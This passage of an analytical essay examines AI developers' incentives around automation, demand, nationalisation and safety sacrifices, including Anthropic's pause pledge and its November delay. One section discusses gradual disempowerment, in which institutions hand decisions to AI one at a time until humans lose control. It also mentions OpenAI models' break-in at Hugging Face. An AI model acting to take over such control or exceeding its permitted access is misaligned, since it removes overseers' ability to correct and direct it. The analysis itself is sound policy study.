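Money saved on wages goes to someone else, who may spend it. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners removes the problem only if owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* of their profits on the same firms' products. The required share is half in their illustration, but in the ten-firm example it is 167%, which is impossible.

But the model covers only one sector. In a whole economy, the developer and the employer's owners also spend some of the money they receive. Suppose the worker who earned 60 and spent 50 is replaced by AI costing 30. The developer spends 25 of its 30 on chips, electricity and staff. The employer's owners spend 15 of their extra 30 on themselves and invest 5 in a new building. Total spending then falls by 5 rather than 50.

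When spending shifts from consumption to investment, a grocer loses sales while a chip maker and a builder gain them, so a developer that sold to grocers has to find customers among the builders. Investment is also a less dependable source of demand than consumption, because most of it goes ahead only if someone expects later sales. For example, a data centre that opens in 2028 needs paying users in 2029.

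Governments could replace the income workers lose to automation with transfers funded from the new profits. Amodei discussed tax policy in a June 2026 essay and said Anthropic was releasing a policy framework for job displacement and intended to support it with substantial funding. This suggests that at least one developer takes the threat seriously. Supporting such policies is also a cheap response for a developer, because the company doesn't have to sell fewer agents.

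A fall in labour's share of national income, the part employees receive as pay and benefits, wouldn't by itself show that customers were running out of money. If national income grew by 5% while labour's share fell from 50% to 49%, total pay would rise by about 3%. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. A developer would have more cause to worry if total pay fell and other spending didn't make up the difference.

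### When owning shares might not help

Even if demand holds up, the owners of a successful developer might not benefit in the way shareholders usually do. heise online's *Investments are donations* described a notice on OpenAI's website in which the company once warned investors that they could lose all their money and should think of the investment as a donation. OpenAI explained that the role of money after AGI was hard to predict.

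The warning covers two very different futures. An investor whose shares became worthless might not need the money if AGI made nearly everything cheap, but she might need it badly if AGI left a few people, or AI systems, in control of land, energy and computers. Investors bought shares anyway, perhaps because they thought both futures unlikely, or because holding other assets wouldn't protect them. The notice also said that OpenAI's duty to its mission came before any duty to make a profit, which gave the company some legal protection if returns disappointed investors for more ordinary reasons.

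Owners could also lose control to a government. Nolan listed possible nationalisation and the fight with the Pentagon among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thought the filing might have left out the risk that the government takes control without buying the company.

The American constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation". In Porcaro's example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Buying all of them would cost $200 million, but the government could gain control by buying 51% for $102 million. Taking control of Anthropic could cost far less in proportion to its value, because the special shares held by its trust and founders control the company but carry no right to profits. A court might value those shares at much less than the $1.4 trillion the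 company hoped to be worth. Porcaro expects shareholders would sue, and thinks engineers might leave and judges might be sceptical of such an unusual seizure.

A government may not need to own a developer to direct it. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. He thinks the law's ambiguities help both sides, and that what it allows depends on exactly what the government demands. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the label was retaliation, but an appeals panel upheld it in September, according to Nolan.

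The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that full state control in the US or China would depend on how dangerous the government thought AI was and on sudden leaps in capability. That makes the most successful developer the most likely to be nationalized. Commercial failure could also lead to nationalization. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them.

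None of this gives shareholders much reason to want a less capable system. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the government seizes Anthropic's two controlling shares, and that the ordinary shares then lose half their value. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the expected loss is $35 billion, or 2.5%. A developer that deliberately fell behind its rivals could easily lose more. The founders have more to fear than other shareholders because the seizure would take away all their control.

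### Handing over decisions one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that owners might also lose control without anyone seizing it and without any AI system rebelling or escaping. It points out that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them do so.

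Competition drives the process. Kulveit and his co-authors find the same concern in an earlier paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. That paper described pressure on institutions to automate their own decisions so they can work faster, and to prefer trading with other automated companies so they can close deals faster. A firm whose managers still read every contract would fall behind its competitors, and automated companies would be less inclined to trade with it.

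Managers may hand control of a company to AI one decision at a time, without ever choosing to give it up altogether. Suppose a company makes 20 kinds of decision, from setting prices to choosing suppliers, and letting AI make any one of them raises output by 3%. Refusing to automate one of them makes little difference. But the gains multiply, and 1.03 to the power 20 is about 1.8, so a company that keeps people in charge of all 20 produces only about 55% as much as a fully automated rival.

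Ngo expected shareholders to remove chief executives who could no longer improve on AI's advice. Shareholders could lose control in the same way. They would still have the right to dismiss an AI that ran their company, but they would have to judge its performance from AI-prepared accounts, probably with another AI advising them. Shareholders already depend on managers they can't fully check, but they can at least understand what a human manager might want, and courts can imprison managers.

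*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. In the example, if AI instead stopped improving after the sixth kind of decision, managers would keep the other 14, and taking back the first six would reduce output by about 16%. The example also assumes that AI alone is always better, but where people still catch enough expensive mistakes, competition favours companies that keep those people.

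### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Court documents had also revealed an old company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

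Mills gathered years of remarks by Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research and giving orders to people, and raised the possibility that AI might one day distribute economic resources, perhaps according to human values. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI. The argument for handing over control is easiest to see with self-driving cars, because if they kill fewer people than human drivers do, requiring a human driver leads to more deaths.

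Others objected to the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expected one welcomed it.

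Amodei answered the same day. He said that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He wrote that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He would not hand governing over to AI, but he said more independence for AI was often desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). He also accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026).

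Amodei and his critics therefore agree, at least in public, that AI should not govern. It remains an open question whether a society can automate one task after another and still govern itself, and Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that it can. Amodei also seems to see some danger in such automation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that he thought AI's ability to improve itself might need limits. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

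The critics' statements also aren't conclusive evidence of what their companies will build. OpenAI sells agents, as Anthropic does, and Mills found that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash. A company could make the same criticisms just to avoid that backlash, without changing its products.

### Why distant threats carry little weight

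Companies discount the future, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. Suppose a developer would lose $1 trillion if its customers' incomes collapsed or its owners lost control, and launching a new agent raises the chance of this by two percentage points. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the present cost of that added risk depends heavily on when the loss would occur.

| Years until the loss | Value today of losing $1 trillion ($ billion) | Average cost of launching the agent ($ billion) |
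|---|---|---|
| 3 | 751 | 15 |
| 10 | 386 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 149 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 22 | 0.4 |

If the agent would add $5 billion to profits, the developer should hold it back when the loss is three or ten years away and launch it when the loss is 20 or 40 years away. Discounting therefore explains the behavior of managers who see these threats as a problem for another generation better than that of the leading developers. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs have convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

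Shared costs explain more because they matter whenever the losses would occur. The figure of two percentage points assumes that launching the agent makes a difference. If a rival would sell a similar agent to the same customers next month, the launch adds almost nothing to the danger, and holding it back saves the developer almost nothing. Holding it back would also preserve little of the spending that automation removes, and most of that spending would have gone to other companies.

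Managers may also expect to stay in charge whatever happens to everyone else. Anthropic's founders have some reason to expect this, since Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they will largely run the company indefinitely and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. But their votes protect them only from other shareholders. A government could take the share that carries those votes, and the votes are of little use for supervising decisions that nobody in the company can check. A founder who hands such decisions to AI may think the company can take them back at any time. In the example with 20 kinds of decision, taking them back would cut the company's output by 45% while its rivals carried on.

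## What developers did when revenue and caution conflicted

Founders who expect to stay in charge still have to decide how much profit to give up for safety, and their decisions are better evidence of their motives than their speeches. A decision is most informative when it costs the company money it could have kept, but few decisions are that clear. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most well-documented cases come from one of them, Anthropic. Outsiders usually learn of a decision only if the company announces it, and companies are more willing to announce a sacrifice than a safety measure they skipped. A well-publicised sacrifice can also make up for the lost money by attracting customers, staff or sympathetic regulators.

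### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. First-round backers could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns mattered only if the company became extremely successful, but it also reduced the reward for gambling on that success. For example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Suppose a careful plan is certain to make her stake worth $1 billion, while a reckless plan has a 20% chance of making it worth $10 billion and otherwise leaves her with nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $2 billion on average, so she prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $200 million on average, so she prefers the careful plan.

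OpenAI gave up the cap on investors' profits in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft did, and a right to more shares if the price rises enough over 15 years. Under the old structure, all further profit would have gone to the non-profit once every investor had reached the cap, whereas most of it would now go to other shareholders.

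The need for capital explains the change well. SoftBank, which led a planned $40 billion investment in March 2025, had disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Rivalry is also a plausible explanation, since OpenAI wanted the money to keep up with its competitors.

OpenAI at first planned to take away its non-profit's power to appoint the company's board, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The final terms require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the non-profit can halt a release. OpenAI accepted these limits under pressure from public officials, so its acceptance is weak evidence that its investors or customers wanted them.

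### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. It removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. The company replaced the pledge with promises of regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases and safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding.

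Anthropic could still pause, but only if it led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

His reasoning follows the rivalry position and applies best to a company in second place. A pause by the leader could do more good, but when two developers are almost level, each can decide that the other is ahead, and then neither pauses.

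The old promise had also become far more expensive to keep. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge. A long pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost its owners $400 million in 2023 and $38 billion in February 2026. The timing therefore fits the profit motive as well as Kaplan's explanation. The two are hard to separate because investors were paying largely for Anthropic's place in the race. Dropping the promise somewhat damaged the company's reputation for caution but did not obviously reduce its revenue.

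### Slowing down only together

Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a further warning that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

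In these warnings, Anthropic acknowledges the conflict but does not show how it would resolve it. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be natural in a document for investors, who might not welcome such sacrifices.

Dario Amodei had already proposed three steps in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Giving evaluators access costs little directly, though they may publish findings the company would rather keep quiet. Slowing down would cost much more, and Amodei made that depend on the rest of the industry.

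Many employees of the leading developers see the same obstacle. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" as a problem for both companies and countries.

Critics noticed that a general slowdown would also benefit the leading company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. If every developer slowed by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead and spend less to do so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, discussing an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

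### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally slowing some of its work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

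Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model would have added $2 billion a month to sales, a six-week delay would lose the company $3 billion in sales, or about $2.5 billion after subtracting the cost of serving customers. The true loss could be much lower, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay and might improve the model.

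A long pause on releases could cost more. If Anthropic's sales fell by half over 12 weeks, as a typical frontier model's share of revenue does on OpenRouter, it would take in about $4.4 billion less than if sales had held at the third-quarter rate. But the company had released Fable 5.2 earlier in November, so a pause of a few weeks might cost very little.

The training delay seems to have gained little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the waiting period to help more, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI research speeds up. He also estimated the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants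 the law to require.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

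Amodei had recently described a larger slowdown. On the day of the listing, he told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström likened the new measures to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

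The estimates of lost days don't account for Amodei's stated purpose for the delay, which was to make the model better aligned and its weights harder to steal. Six weeks of good security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. It could also be valuable commercially, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying Anthropic. A company interested only in profit might therefore accept some delay to prevent the theft.

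Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was a sacrifice in itself. A third thought an insider would expose a fake pause. The 14-day wait is a very small commitment, but it is easier to interpret because its only obvious commercial benefit is good publicity.

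ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, which added well over $100 billion to the company's value. The week before, the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

The market was not necessarily rewarding caution. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month, probably the same one, so part of the announcement was not new. Nolan also reported weekend rumours that the company had found a way to defeat some encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Some buyers may have been attracted by the power of Anthropic's models, whatever they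 thought of the delay.

OpenAI has also slowed down, though under more pressure. Sam Altman said that its models' break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause after an accident shows that managers respond to a danger they have seen, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up revenue to prevent one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

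### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, but still released a model that was much better at hacking than the previous one.

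Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which gave it a stronger reason to act during training. A developer that runs its own model can add a filter later or close an abuser's account. Once anyone can download the weights, users can remove such filters, and the developer can't take the model back.

Moonshot probably lost some customers who test their own networks by attacking them because of the choice. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December, so the company kept its lead among open developers. Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid restrictions on its models in other countries. A single score can't show how much the decision came from concern for victims and how much from a wish to protect its market.

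### The charge that Anthropic is racing

In the week Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists among them the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause.

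People with such different views can agree that Anthropic is unsafe without agreeing on what it should do. Anthropic could also be more careful than its rivals and still take risks that outsiders find unacceptable.

Amodei's November essay, published twelve days after the statement, is Anthropic's fullest answer to the charge of racing. He said the company's strategy, a "race to the top", was to show that responsible practices were possible and use competition to spread them. For example, Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denied that the strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI.

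He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

Amodei acknowledged that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He defended doing so because a leading company has more influence over the others, but conceded that a company can also influence others to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz used that concession to argue that if Anthropic could spread good practices from second place, it could slow down by more than six weeks without losing all its influence. Amodei's evidence about recruits doesn't settle how much influence it would lose.

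### What Anthropic's structure can protect

Shareholders could eventually press Anthropic to delay less, but its status as a public benefit corporation gives directors a legal defence if they refuse. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors had a duty to shareholders to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was so high, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. A public benefit corporation's charter, by contrast, is meant to let directors weigh other interests against the price.

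The same freedom lets directors choose profit. Under Delaware law, a court will usually accept how a director balances these interests if the decision was informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance. A person harmed by an AI system might have other claims, but can't sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. In its annual progress report, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic sets its own definition of success and assesses itself against it.

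The Long-Term Benefit Trust can do more, because it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. If the board ignored a serious danger, the trustees could replace most of its members, and the new directors could dismiss Amodei. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has no vote on general shareholder matters. The trust can stop a training run only through the directors.

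Even the trust's majority may not exist in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know exactly when others can change or dissolve it. Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

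The founders have the strongest protection, since a special share gives them 50.1% of general votes, which prevents an impatient investor from taking over the company. But they also own equity in it. Huamani reported that Amodei's net worth rose from just over $14 billion before the listing to $22.7 billion on the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the pledge is voluntary, and a founder who plans to give money away may still want more to give.

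Shareholders can also apply pressure without votes. If they sell, the share price falls, which reduces the value of employees' shares and the amount Anthropic can raise by issuing new shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it burned billions of dollars.

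Neither the trust nor the founders can release Anthropic from its contracts for computing power. EconoTimes put the company's committed infrastructure spending at $900.9 billion, about 11 times the $81 billion raised in the share sale.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of such a structure comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The November delay was at best a mild test. Amodei has promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, but he has not yet had to defend a long delay to shareholders losing money because of it.
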